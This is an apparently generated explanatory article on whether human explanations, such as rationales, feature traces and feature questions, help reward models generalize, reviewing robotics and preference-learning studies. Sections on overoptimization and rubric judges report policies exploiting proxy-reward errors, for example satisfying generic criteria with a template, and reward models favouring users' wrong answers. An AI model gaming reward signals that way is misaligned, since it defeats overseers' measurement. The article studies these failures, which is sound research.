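# Do explanations written for humans help reward models generalize?

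## What reward models learn from comparisons, and what an explanation could add

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot's path across a room, by how much people would prefer it. Developers use reward models where nobody can write the scoring rule by hand, as when judging whether a summary is fair. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) splits the training of an AI system into two steps. The first trains a reward model on a person's feedback to learn what to achieve, and the second uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to learn how to achieve it. Any error in the reward model therefore becomes an error in the goal of the second step.

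The feedback usually comes as preference pairs. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book, describes the usual recipe: take a language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, and adjust the whole until preferred responses get higher numbers than rejected ones. The rule that connects scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the chance that a person prefers response A to response B at

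P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a deficit of 2 gives 0.12. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the loss, while a badly misranked pair adds a lot. Adding 5 to every score would leave every prediction the same, because only the differences between scores matter.

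A label of this kind holds one bit, which records which response won but not why. The lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, from the RLHF Book, lists this among the method's weak points: preferences have many dimensions, and training reduces them to one number.

### An example with two features

Suppose that the reward depends on two features of a response:

reward = w1 × accuracy + w2 × length.

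Suppose also that in every training pair one response is a unit more accurate and a unit longer than the other, a difference of (1, 1), and that raters choose it 88 per cent of the time. Its lead in reward is w1 + w2, and the formula depends on the weights only through this sum. The labels therefore fix the sum at 2 but do not determine how it is split between w1 and w2, and a million more pairs like these would not either. The split starts to matter when the more accurate response in a pair is the shorter one.

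| Learned weights (accuracy, length) | Predicted preference for the first response, training pair (1, 1) | Predicted preference for the first response, test pair (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one of the many rules that fit its training data. Plain gradient descent from zero would move both weights by the same amount at every step, because the two features always change together in training. It would stop at (1, 1), which gives the two responses in the test pair equal scores.

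In real reward models, the bias comes from less visible sources. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading open-weight reward models and found that their values differed depending on the language model they were built on. Those built on Llama favoured words related to agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words related to communion. Architecture also matters. A reward model can have its own scoring layer, or it can derive the score from the probabilities a language model gives to the words of the response. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin et al. (2026) found that reward models without a scoring layer rely more on superficial word-level cues and often generalize worse.

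If the rater adds the reason "it is more accurate", a learner that takes this to mean that length has no weight is left with only (2, 0), which ranks the test pair correctly. More labels of the same sort could not have settled the choice of weights.

The same sentence can also make the learner's predictions worse. Suppose people do care somewhat about length, perhaps because longer answers are more thorough, and the true weights are (2, 1). The training pairs now have a lead of 3, and a learner that ignores length attributes all of it to accuracy, which gives weights of (3, 0). Take a pair that differs by (0.2, −1), so that the first response is slightly more accurate but one unit shorter. Its true lead is 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, and people would choose the second response about 65 per cent of the time. The learner computes a lead of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and predicts that they would choose the first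 response about 65 per cent of the time. It makes this error because it treated the rater's reason, which was true but incomplete, as complete.

An explanation narrows the set of rules that a learner considers. If the right rule is still in that set, the learner needs less data and has fewer ways to go wrong on new cases. But if the explanation excludes the right rule, the learner will not find it even with more data.

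Perfect correlation between two features is artificial, but the same problem arises when the correlation is imperfect. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss directly to a language model and treats the change in its word probabilities as the reward. They distinguished causal features, which make a response better, from spurious ones, which only accompany better responses in training. Under a linear approximation, they proved that even with unlimited data, training generally puts weight on a spurious feature if preferred responses have more of it on average or if it correlates with a causal feature.

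There is an exception. If raters' choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with only causal features in it, and the features were not perfectly collinear, ordinary logistic regression would recover the right weights with unlimited data. But we can't count on real raters to choose this way, and the experiments agree with the theorem. In tests on neural networks with the correlation reversed, accuracy was near 25 per cent whether training used 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

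### Three tests of generalization

A reward model can generalize well in one sense and badly in another, so it helps to keep three tests apart.

The mildest kind is shifted data, where the task stays the same but a correlation breaks. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a plain-language account of the work by Moya and colleagues, describes a test in which a small language model chose between two hotels. Price, star rating, amenities and distance to a convention centre determined which hotel was better. In training, irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size had a 0.99 correlation with the better hotel. The trained model chose correctly 92 per cent of the time while the correlation held, 74 per cent when the experimenters removed it, and 64 per cent when they reversed it.

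Reward models that perform about equally on familiar data can differ on new tasks. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares reward models that have a separate scoring layer with the implicit rewards of DPO. Both kinds were trained on one collection of preferences and tested on five others, including summaries and answers to questions researched on the web. On familiar data they were about level, with the scoring-layer models ahead in 52 per cent of comparisons. On unfamiliar data the scoring-layer models were ahead in over 90 per cent, and DPO's rewards lost 3 points of accuracy on average and up to 7.

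The third test uses outputs optimized against the reward model itself. The optimizer systematically shifts the data toward whatever the model overrates. In the two-feature example, the true weights are (2, 0) and the learned weights are (1, 1). A change that adds a unit of padding and removes half a unit of accuracy raises the learned reward by 0.5, so an optimizer will make it as often as it can, even though each such change lowers the true reward by 1.

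Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They optimized against the proxies with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The gold score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. For best-of-n it followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the original ones and α and β depend on the proxy. The benefit peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Proxies trained on more data gave better gold scores.

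That curve is common but not universal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is unchanged, so best-of-n selection against the proxy does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors line up with something an optimizer can exploit.

Writing criteria in plain words does not by itself remove such errors. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, using a judge model to check its answers against rubrics, which are lists of written criteria. On a separate set of hard medical questions, the judge's score rose to 72 per cent. A stronger judge graded the same answers against the same kind of criteria, and its score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined. Many of the criteria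 were generic, such as "well-organized", and a model can satisfy those with a template. Yang and colleagues did not train the judge on preference pairs, so the result shows what can happen when a model is optimized against written criteria but provides little evidence about using written reasons as training data.

*RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found that best-of-n tests generally tracked the quality of the systems trained afterwards better than accuracy on pairs did. A later benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2025), combines best-of-n testing with prompts that the models have not seen before. If an explanation raises accuracy on held-out pairs, that result is useful, but it doesn't show what happens when a system is optimized against the reward model.

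### Shortcuts in current reward models

Recent measurements suggest that reward models often fail to pick the right rule. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (July 2026), Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of a preference dataset, with each pair appearing in 20 of the subsets. For each pair, they compared the model's probability of the correct choice with and without that pair in training. A large gap means the model memorized the pair and could not have worked it out from the rest. They then looked for features of the responses that predicted the gap.

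In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 chatbots, the identity of the chatbot predicted memorization better than anything except how strongly the rater preferred the winner. The reward models linked the style of certain chatbots with winning and memorized the cases where those chatbots lost. Raters would not give the chatbot's identity as a reason for liking an answer.

For length, by contrast, the models applied "longer is better" to pairs they had never seen and memorized the exceptions. The most heavily memorized pairs included some whose winning response was very short, sometimes a single word. This is a problem for generalization because the length rule carries over to new pairs, where the memorized exceptions don't help. These are associations from a regression, with only five held-out runs per pair, and they don't establish what happens inside the model. However, a reduced rerun with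 a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five finished reward models, most of them near the top of the rankings. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics, where an answer can be made longer and stay correct. They compared a wrong answer with a correct one of about 171 words on average, and then with a padded correct one of about 477. An older model picked the correct answer at chance level when it was concise and at a high rate when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite fault and would rank a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity. The aim was sound, since length doesn't make an answer correct, but the curation led the models to penalize length instead of ignoring it.

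The same five models also tended to side with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a model ranked correctly on its own and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then scored the user's wrong answer highest in roughly 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Removing a single direction from the model's internal state largely fixed the length problem, but it could not reduce faulty agreement without some loss of helpful agreement or another trade-off. People can easily name the concept of "agreeing with the user", but these models do not seem to represent it separately from useful signals.

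Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis in top-ranked reward models and in human evaluators. If a rater chose an answer partly for its bold text, the bold text is part of why it won, which complicates calling it "spurious". Moya and colleagues accept that such features can influence annotators, but call a feature spurious if it should not decide the comparison. Likewise, a rater who says "it was more accurate" may be giving the rule they endorse, which may not be the one that produced the label.

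Benchmarks can contain shortcuts too. *UNMASK* (2026) searched *RewardBench 2* for surface features that predict the right answer and found length and formatting in one subset and markdown headers in another. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals predicted the label with a precision of 1.00. A reward model could gain points by relying on these features, a habit the benchmark should expose.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared training data with 10 and 90 per cent spurious correlation and found that models often, but not always, did worse at the higher level. Preference-based training was relatively robust on mathematics.

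### The claim and the rival view

People who favour explanations start from the problem in the two-feature example, which is that labels are consistent with many rules. When people explain a choice, a few words are usually enough to convey which rule they mean, because they share features, concepts and reasons. Advocates argue that a reward model given the same material will extend the preference to new cases much as another person would. The
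 view that labels leave the rule undetermined is widely shared. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) argues that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward from wrong alternatives, a failure known in robot preference learning as causal confusion. Verhoeven and colleagues consider encouraging dependence on causally relevant features especially promising, though they did not try it.

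The rival view is that labels suffice and that human categories mostly get in the way. Leike and colleagues based their research programme on the assumption that a model with enough capacity and the right algorithms can learn a user's intentions from feedback accurately enough. Models had already learned fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from labelled examples without being given a definition. Some intentions may be impossible to state precisely. On this view, a list of named features limits in advance what the reward can depend on, and the list will be too short. Leike and colleagues knew that learned models did poorly outside their training data, but they considered this relevant to their assumption rather than a contradiction of it.

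Tie training puts the labels-only argument into practice. The trainer adds pairs of equally good responses and picks each winner at random. In the two-feature example with true weights (2, 0), two equally accurate responses of different length form a tie, with a difference of (0, 1). Random labels on that pair make the loss smallest at w2 = 0, which selects (2, 0) without an explanation. The method also works when the true weights are (2, 1), the case where the rater's reason failed. A real tie then differs by (1, −2), so random labels push the weights towards w1 = 2 × w2. Combined with w1 + w2 = 3, this gives exactly (2, 1).

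In the hotel test, adding 30 per cent of well-chosen ties raised accuracy from 74 to 83 per cent when the correlation was removed and from 64 to 87 per cent when it was reversed. Accuracy on familiar data stayed at 92 per cent. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) later reduced spurious reliance by a comparable amount with fewer ties, by choosing those that the model was most wrong to separate. The two options in a tie only have to differ in a spurious feature, which nobody has to name. A person who deliberately builds corrective pairs or writes down a reason can correct only for features they have thought of.

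But somebody has to find the ties by judging that two responses are equally good, and a rater who is impressed by length will wrongly favour the longer one. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much work each method takes. Suitable labels could do everything the reason did in the example, so the case for explanations depends on a sentence taking less work to produce than a set of carefully matched pairs. It also depends on the reward model learning well from the sentence, which is not guaranteed. In one experiment, a reward model trained on bare labels beat one trained with written justifications.

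Explanations come in several forms. A feature is a measurable property of behaviour, such as a robot's distance from an obstacle, that a person teaches to the learner or marks as relevant. A concept bottleneck is a model that predicts named human concepts, then computes its answer from those alone. A rationale briefly states why one item of a pair was preferred. A critique compares the strengths and faults of two responses in writing and at greater length. A scalar reward model outputs only a number, whereas a generative reward model writes a critique and then states its choice. Trainers can reward a generative model just for choosing the response that matches the label (outcome supervision), or also for the quality of its critique (process supervision).

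These forms limit the rules a reward model can learn to very different degrees. A strict concept bottleneck excludes every rule that its vocabulary cannot express. A rationale in the training text makes some rules easier to learn than others without excluding any, so a bad rationale does less harm than a bad bottleneck, though a good one may also help less.

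## Teaching a robot each feature before the reward

Robotics researchers ran an early, very literal test of whether explanations help. They had people teach a robot one feature at a time, and only then how much each feature counts. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for a robot that lacks a single feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended it to rewards that people build from scratch.

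In their example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, and a person does not want it to pass over a laptop. The person could demonstrate a good path, but a demonstration, like a preference label, is consistent with many rules. The person might have wanted the cup upright, or might just like curved paths.

Roboticists had two standard ways of dealing with this. Engineers could write the features by hand, such as height above the table, so that the robot only had to learn their weights. This takes little data, but it fails when a user cares about something the engineers left out. Or a neural network could learn the reward directly from the raw positions of joints and objects. This doesn't require a list of features, but the network needs many varied demonstrations to rule out incorrect rewards. Bobu and colleagues wanted a short list of features without needing an engineer to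 write it.

### From a trace to a reward

Their solution was the feature trace, a partial trajectory along which one feature steadily falls. (A trace run backwards shows it rising.) To teach closeness to the laptop, the person places the cup directly above the laptop, where the feature is highest, and moves the arm away until the distance feels comfortable. The person doesn't have to assign any numbers, or say in words which features matter, as people do in later methods. A few traces in different directions and from different heights cover the space around the laptop.

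Each state on a trace should have a higher feature value than every state after it. A trace of 31 states, which was about average in the experiments, therefore gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces give 4,650. A small neural network φ reads the state and outputs one number, and training fits it to

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = σ(φ(s) − φ(s′)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with its usual loss, applied to one feature instead of the whole reward. The order within a trace doesn't show how its values compare with those in other traces, so a second loss term treats all starting points as equal in value and does the same for all end points. These pairs are ties, as in tie training. Ten traces yield only 90 such pairs, so the second term gets ten times the weight.

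Once the robot has its features, the reward is a weighted sum:

r(s) = θ1 φ1(s) + θ2 φ2(s) + …

The reward of a path is the sum of the rewards of its states. The robot now has to learn only one weight per feature, which it can do from a few demonstrations. It plans paths under its current weights and compares their feature totals with those of the demonstrated paths. If its paths spend more time near the laptop than the demonstrated ones, the weight on closeness becomes more negative. A person can also push the arm while it moves, and the robot then adjusts the weight of the feature that the push changed most.

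### What the experiments compared

The baseline was a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrated behaviour. It trained a larger network to compute the reward from 27 coordinates of joints and objects. To make the comparison fair, Bobu and colleagues had an expert choose varied demonstrations for the baseline. The baseline also received more data points, because a demonstration had about twice as many states as a trace. The test covered 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any training trace.

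In the first set of tasks, the robot already had two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third. The reward with the taught feature was closer to the true reward than the baseline was at every amount of data. Its error kept falling with more traces, whereas the baseline's error did not steadily fall with more data and depended heavily on which demonstrations it received.

In the second set, the robot started with no features. It received up to ten traces per feature and one to three demonstrations, while the baseline received 10 to 30 demonstrations. The baseline eventually learned the reward well when it depended only on height above the table, but fell behind when the reward combined two or three features.

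Twelve people who were new to the method, mostly young men with technical backgrounds, then taught three features with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features had errors much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's. The remaining gap to the expert was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with only 12 participants, this is weak evidence that there was no gap. The experimenters told participants which features to teach, so the study did not test whether people can identify the right features for themselves.

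When only one feature was missing, rewards built on these novices' features still beat the baseline, even though the baseline had expert demonstrations from the real arm. When every feature came from novices, the rewards no longer reliably beat it. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the awkward simulator and the baseline's better data. Their explanation is reasonable, but the paper still lacks evidence that ordinary users can build a whole reward this way.

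### Where the gain came from

Bobu and colleagues give three reasons for the improvement. First, teaching features first lets the robot learn what matters separately from how to trade it off. Second, traces include bad states, such as the cup right above the laptop, which good demonstrations avoid. Third, a trace orders its states relative to each other, while a demonstration only gives information about the total reward of a path.

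None of these reasons requires people to understand the features. A person does have to recognise a feature to give a trace for it. That explains how the supervision became available, but it doesn't show that a reward generalizes better because its parts make sense to people. The comparison with the baseline can't show whether it does, because the two methods differed in the kind of input, the density of the labels and the form of the reward. A cleaner test, which neither paper reports, would give the raw-state network thousands of ordered pairs too, ranked by total reward.

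The set-up also favoured the taught features, because the true reward was always a weighted sum of the features on the robot's list. The right rule was therefore always available to the robot. In the two-feature example of accuracy and length, this corresponds to a rater giving a complete reason.

As a control, Bobu and colleagues fitted weighted sums of one to ten random features, each computed by an untrained network. These did worse than the raw-state baseline, so having a short list of features is not enough. But random features are both irrelevant to the task and meaningless to people, so the control doesn't show which of the two matters.

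Learning theory gives some support to the idea that dividing a problem into parts can help by itself. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) considered a self-driving car accident that requires three failures at once, each with a probability of about one in a million. If the failures are nearly independent, the probability of the accident is about 1.3 in 10^18. Checking each part takes millions of examples, while checking the whole system directly would take about 10^18. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the parts as semantically meaningful, but their proof uses only the near-independence. A robot's reward doesn't get the full benefit because it is a weighted sum of features, so an error in one feature changes the total in proportion to that feature's weight.

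*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies a learner that must predict the last symbol of a chain. An unknown rule produces the chain one symbol at a time over T steps, and the steps need not mean anything to a person. The number of training examples needed can grow in proportion to T if they show only the last symbol, but it does not depend on T if they show the whole chain and the rule's complexity is limited in a standard way.

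However, dividing a learning problem into steps does not always help. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) proves that there are families of rules for which a single step takes many examples to learn, but every rule gives the same answer after two steps. Someone who needs only that answer can learn it without any examples, so learning the single step would be wasted effort.

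Two later robot studies come closer to separating the possible causes. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) studied features whose importance depends on circumstances, such as distance from a stove, which matters only when the stove is hot. Simulated users answered the same number of questions, 100, for each method. For the single-feature method, the questions were about a single feature, such as which of two states better respects the distance from the stove. For the baselines, they were about which state was better overall. The robot then learned new rewards from a few ordinary comparisons. With 5 to 10 of these, the single-feature method was up to 15 per cent more accurate than the baselines.

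So narrow questions can beat the same number of broad ones. But the method also started from interpretable features, and the one that depended on context was specified in advance. When all three features depended on context and the method had to divide 300 questions among them, its lead shrank. This is good evidence for targeted questions, but weaker evidence on whether the target has to be a human concept.

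In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) stopped teaching features separately, reasoning that people may be unable to break down what they care about into teachable parts. They showed a person three trajectories and asked which two were most similar. A network learned a representation that placed similar trajectories close together, and the robot used that representation to learn rewards. With 1,000 simulated answers, this method produced more accurate rewards than either pre-training on 1,000 preference comparisons or using features that a network had learned without human input.

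The gain probably came from similarity judgements that reflected what matters in the task. Teaching features one by one cannot explain it, because nobody named or isolated a feature here. The simulation guaranteed this match, since the simulated person judged similarity by the same four features that determined the test rewards. With ten real people, the improvement in rewards was significant but much smaller. The study suggests that the features people use can help a reward model even if people can't put them into words.

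### When a feature is missing or badly taught

If closeness to the laptop is missing from the robot's list of features, no weights on height and cup angle can express the rule. A robot that assumes its list is complete will misread a push away from the laptop as a correction to height or angle. Bobu and colleagues therefore had the robot compare the person's push with the most efficient push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the two differ a lot, the person was probably reacting to something else, and the robot stops and asks for traces to learn a new feature. The person must still be able to teach that feature, which may be hard for something as abstract as comfort.

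The network can also learn the wrong feature from the person's teaching. When the arm moves away from the laptop, its elbow and wrist move too, and the network may learn to track those instead. This is the same problem as in the two-feature example, but it occurs in learning a feature rather than the reward. Bobu and colleagues found it hard to train on positions and orientations together, and got better features by giving the network only one or the other. For the hardest feature, which penalized passing between two objects, the network learned the fine detail only after they cut its input from 27 numbers to the 9 that mattered. Some of the human knowledge in these experiments therefore came from the experimenters' choice of inputs.

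People also teach some features well and neglect others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds on an earlier method that detects neglected features from a person's demonstrations. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and asks the person to compare paths that differ in the neglected features. In simulation, this improved the reward after five questions by an average of 13 per cent compared with standard question selection. If the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it threw away good information and did worse at first, until new answers replaced what it had lost.

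The robot could also tell the person which feature to concentrate on. In a study with 12 people, this instruction and the corrected starting estimates each improved the learned reward, but the experimenters had supplied the correct diagnosis. In simulations with one neglected feature, the instruction helped at first but lowered the reward as questions accumulated. Answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others, and one participant was unsure how much priority to give it. A robot that is taught each feature separately still has to learn later how to trade them off.

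Even a well-taught feature can be too narrow. Bobu and colleagues placed the laptop in several positions during teaching so that the feature would still work when someone moved it, but this doesn't help when the table holds a camera instead. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) point out in *GIFT* that a robot may learn "avoid laptops" when the person meant "avoid liquids near water-sensitive objects". They had a language model compare preferred paths with other paths and write a description of the person's likely intention. When new objects appeared, the model used this description to decide which to treat as the laptop and which to ignore, without changing the learned reward.

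Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, this method beat the next-best one by 7 per cent on the two simpler tasks and 20 per cent on the two harder ones. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or with the same language model but no stated intention. The last comparison is the most informative because it shows that stating the intention helped. However, the correct answers followed from intentions of the same kind, such as "pack art supplies", so a human concept was bound to fit. The method also needs the stated intention to be neither too broad nor too narrow. Amin and colleagues warn that the language model can vary unpredictably in how abstractly it states an intention, and their system cannot abstain when it is uncertain.

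## Asking people which features decided their choice

A feature trace teaches a robot what a feature is. If the robot already has its features, a person can help with less work by saying which of them decided a choice. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) tried this with a simulated car learning how its user wanted it to drive. After each comparison of two drives, the user also said which feature was most responsible for their preference.

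To learn from the answers, the car needs a model of how people choose them. Basu and colleagues assumed that people usually, but not always, name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

P(names feature i) ∝ exp(wi × di)

Here wi is the weight of feature i, and di is how much the two drives differ in it. (The full formula also has a constant for how reliably people answer.) In the earlier example of accuracy and length, the feature question can distinguish the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), which labels could not, because people would name accuracy 88, 50 and 12 per cent of the time respectively. The question is also useful when people's reasons are true but incomplete. With true weights of (2, 1), people would name accuracy about 73 per cent of the time and length about 27 per cent, so a learner that asks often enough will find out that length counts too.

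In simulations with seven driving features and 20 different true rewards, the feature questions led to more accurate rewards, even when the simulated users made mistakes. Ten people then answered 20 questions of each kind and compared the resulting drives in ten test environments. They chose the drive based on the reward learned with feature questions 74 per cent of the time.

That comparison was not quite even, because a question that also asks about features collects two answers instead of one. In a pilot, people also compared drives more reliably when they were asked about features too. Basu and colleagues suggest that their algorithm may have picked easier pairs, which differed in only a few features. So some of the gain may have come from more reliable comparisons rather than from the feature answers.

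### Learning from what people leave out

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people for more information and inferred more from their answers. In their main task, a person teaches a learner which mushrooms to pick. For each pair, the person says which mushroom is better overall and which is better on individual features such as colour or smell, then describes in words which features mattered.

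The training loss combines the two kinds of comparison:

loss = (1 − β) × example loss + β × feature loss

Both parts are Bradley-Terry losses. The example loss compares the total rewards of the two mushrooms, while the feature loss compares their scores on a single feature, such as smell. Features can be compared separately because the reward is a weighted sum of feature scores, each with its own small predictor. The number β sets the balance between the two losses, and 0.5 worked best. The feature answers show which smell a person likes better, but the model still needs the overall choices to learn how much smell matters compared with colour.

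"Pragmatic" in the title refers to the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. If someone says they chose one mushroom over another because of its colour and shape, Peng and colleagues infer that weight did not matter. They then swap the two mushrooms' weights and keep the label, which gives a new training pair without asking the person another question.

In the worked example, mushroom A has the values (0, 1) and mushroom B has (10, 2), and the first feature might be poison content. A person prefers A and mentions only the first feature. Swapping the second feature's values between the mushrooms gives A′ = (0, 2) and B′ = (10, 1), and the method records that the person prefers A′ to B′.

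With a linear reward, A's lead over B is −10w1 − w2, and the lead of A′ over B′ is −10w1 + w2. Reversing the sign of w2 only exchanges the two leads, so the combined loss stays the same. The loss is also bowl-shaped, so for any given w1 it is lowest at w2 = 0. The swap therefore pushes the weight of an unmentioned feature towards zero. In the accuracy and length example, if a rater mentioned only accuracy, the swap would turn the training pair (1, 1) into (1, −1), the test case that the labels did not determine.

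With m unmentioned features, there are 2^m − 1 ways to swap at least one of them, so a person who mentions one of six features produces up to 31 new pairs, and one who mentions one of eight produces up to 127. Some swaps change nothing because the two items already share a value. If each feature has three equally likely values, as the mushrooms' features might, the 31 pairs shrink to about 12 on average. All the new pairs rely on the same claim, that the unmentioned features didn't matter, so if it is false, the mistake can enter the training data many times.

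### Mushrooms, flights and real users

Each mushroom had six features, of which one, three or all six affected the true reward. Simulated users answered every question perfectly. Peng and colleagues measured how much probability the learned reward assigned to the mushrooms that were best under the true reward.

The full method reached an accurate reward from fewer pairs than any alternative, and training on overall choices alone did worst. Removing either the feature comparisons or the swaps made the full method slightly worse. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, as expected, because swapping the other five features creates the most new pairs. Peng and colleagues present these results as learning curves and don't give a single figure for the number of comparisons saved.

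The pairs were random, so no correlation held in training and broke in the test. Enough ordinary labels would have led to the same weights. The experiment is good evidence that reasons speed up learning, but it doesn't test whether they help under a distribution shift.

The second task, booking flights, used descriptions that people had written for *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022). GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features, chosen from eight that included price, airline and number of stops. Across 20 reward functions, the full method again learned faster than training on overall choices.

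This is a harder test of the inference that unmentioned features don't matter. Each weight took one of five values, only one of which was zero. If all five were equally likely, more than six of the eight features mattered to a typical user, yet one user wrote only "one stop that is short". The inference must often have been wrong, but the method still did better than those it was compared with. The full method also learned from feature comparisons, though, which may have made up for some of the errors.

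Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people for the mushroom task and assigned 12 to each type of question. The full method again learned fastest, especially when few features mattered. However, the experimenters had given participants the reward function and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score from it. Participants could see which features had no effect, so the study shows that people can report a rule they have been given, but it doesn't test whether they can identify what drove their own preferences.

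The effort people reported is harder to interpret. Compared with participants who only chose between mushrooms, those who also compared individual features found it harder to describe their preferences (p = 0.02) and took longer (p = 0.03). Those who compared features and also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in difficulty or time. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them. But it is odd that the group with the most to do reported less trouble than the group that compared features without writing descriptions. With 12 people in each group, chance differences between participants could explain this, and a non-significant result is weak evidence that the extra work adds no difficulty or time.

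### When an unmentioned feature matters

People may care about features they don't mention. In Lin and colleagues' flight task, for example, a user who asks for "the JetBlue flight" may also prefer cheap flights but mention only the airline because that is enough to identify the right one. Suppose flying JetBlue is worth 1 to this user, every $100 saved is worth 0.5, and the JetBlue flight is $300 cheaper than its rival. It then leads by 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Swapping the prices to create a new training pair makes the JetBlue flight $300 more expensive, so its lead becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The user would now choose it only about 38 per cent of the time, but it is still labelled the winner. If training on this pair reduces the learner's weight on price to zero, the learner will also score two JetBlue flights equally when only their prices differ.

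What people mention also depends on what they think the listener will do next. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the mushroom task, models a speaker who wants the listener to earn high rewards. The speaker does best to talk about the mushrooms on offer if the listener will make only one choice, but does better to describe the feature that matters most in general if the listener will make many later choices alone. In one simulation, the speaker described the value of green even though green was irrelevant to the choice among the mushrooms on offer. So a speaker can leave out a feature that matters, or mention one that had nothing to do with the present choice. Sumers and colleagues reduced the risk of misreading by having the listener infer both the reward and how far ahead the speaker was thinking.

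The inference from silence assumes that people are teaching, and so mention whatever the learner needs to know. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied what happens when a robot wrongly assumes this. In their example, a robot watches a person walk on the pavement next to some grass. A teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot that expects teaching concludes that walking on the grass is forbidden. But a person who isn't teaching might have picked the pavement by chance.

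Milli and Dragan proved that a robot that mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher never does better than a robot that makes the opposite mistake. The second kind of robot is literal, meaning that it expects no teaching. It does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person, because the teacher adapts to it. With an ordinary person, it does at least as well as any other robot, because it has the right model of that person. In data from 60 people who demonstrated routes through a grid, the literal robot was slightly more accurate even when people were trying to teach, but the difference was not significant. These were demonstrations, not spoken reasons, but the same caution applies to features that nobody mentions.

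As a precaution, Peng and colleagues assumed that an unmentioned feature was irrelevant only to the comparison being made, so they gave it just the two values already in the pair. They did not compare this with the broader assumption that the feature was irrelevant in general, which would have let them give it any possible value. The precaution also helps less than it might seem to, because a linear reward has a single weight for each feature, and every swap pushes that weight towards zero wherever the feature occurs.

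A learner can instead stay undecided about the features a person left out. Merker and colleagues' robot does this when it asks about neglected features. To separate these from irrelevant features, they use a language model to estimate from the task description how likely each feature is to be irrelevant, then pull its weight towards zero in proportion to that likelihood.

Peng and colleagues' method has other limits. Their experiments covered imperfect answers and loosely worded descriptions, but every true reward was a weighted sum of the listed features. They acknowledge that some preferences don't divide up this way, as when someone prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size. The learner also needs the right list of features and a way to change one without disturbing the others. That is easy for a table of mushroom properties, but it's unclear how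 to swap the toxicity of two pieces of text without changing anything else. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adapted the feature loss to free-text reasons as a baseline, without the swaps. This baseline gained little in the paper's main test with a misleading colour cue.

### Letting a language model propose the features

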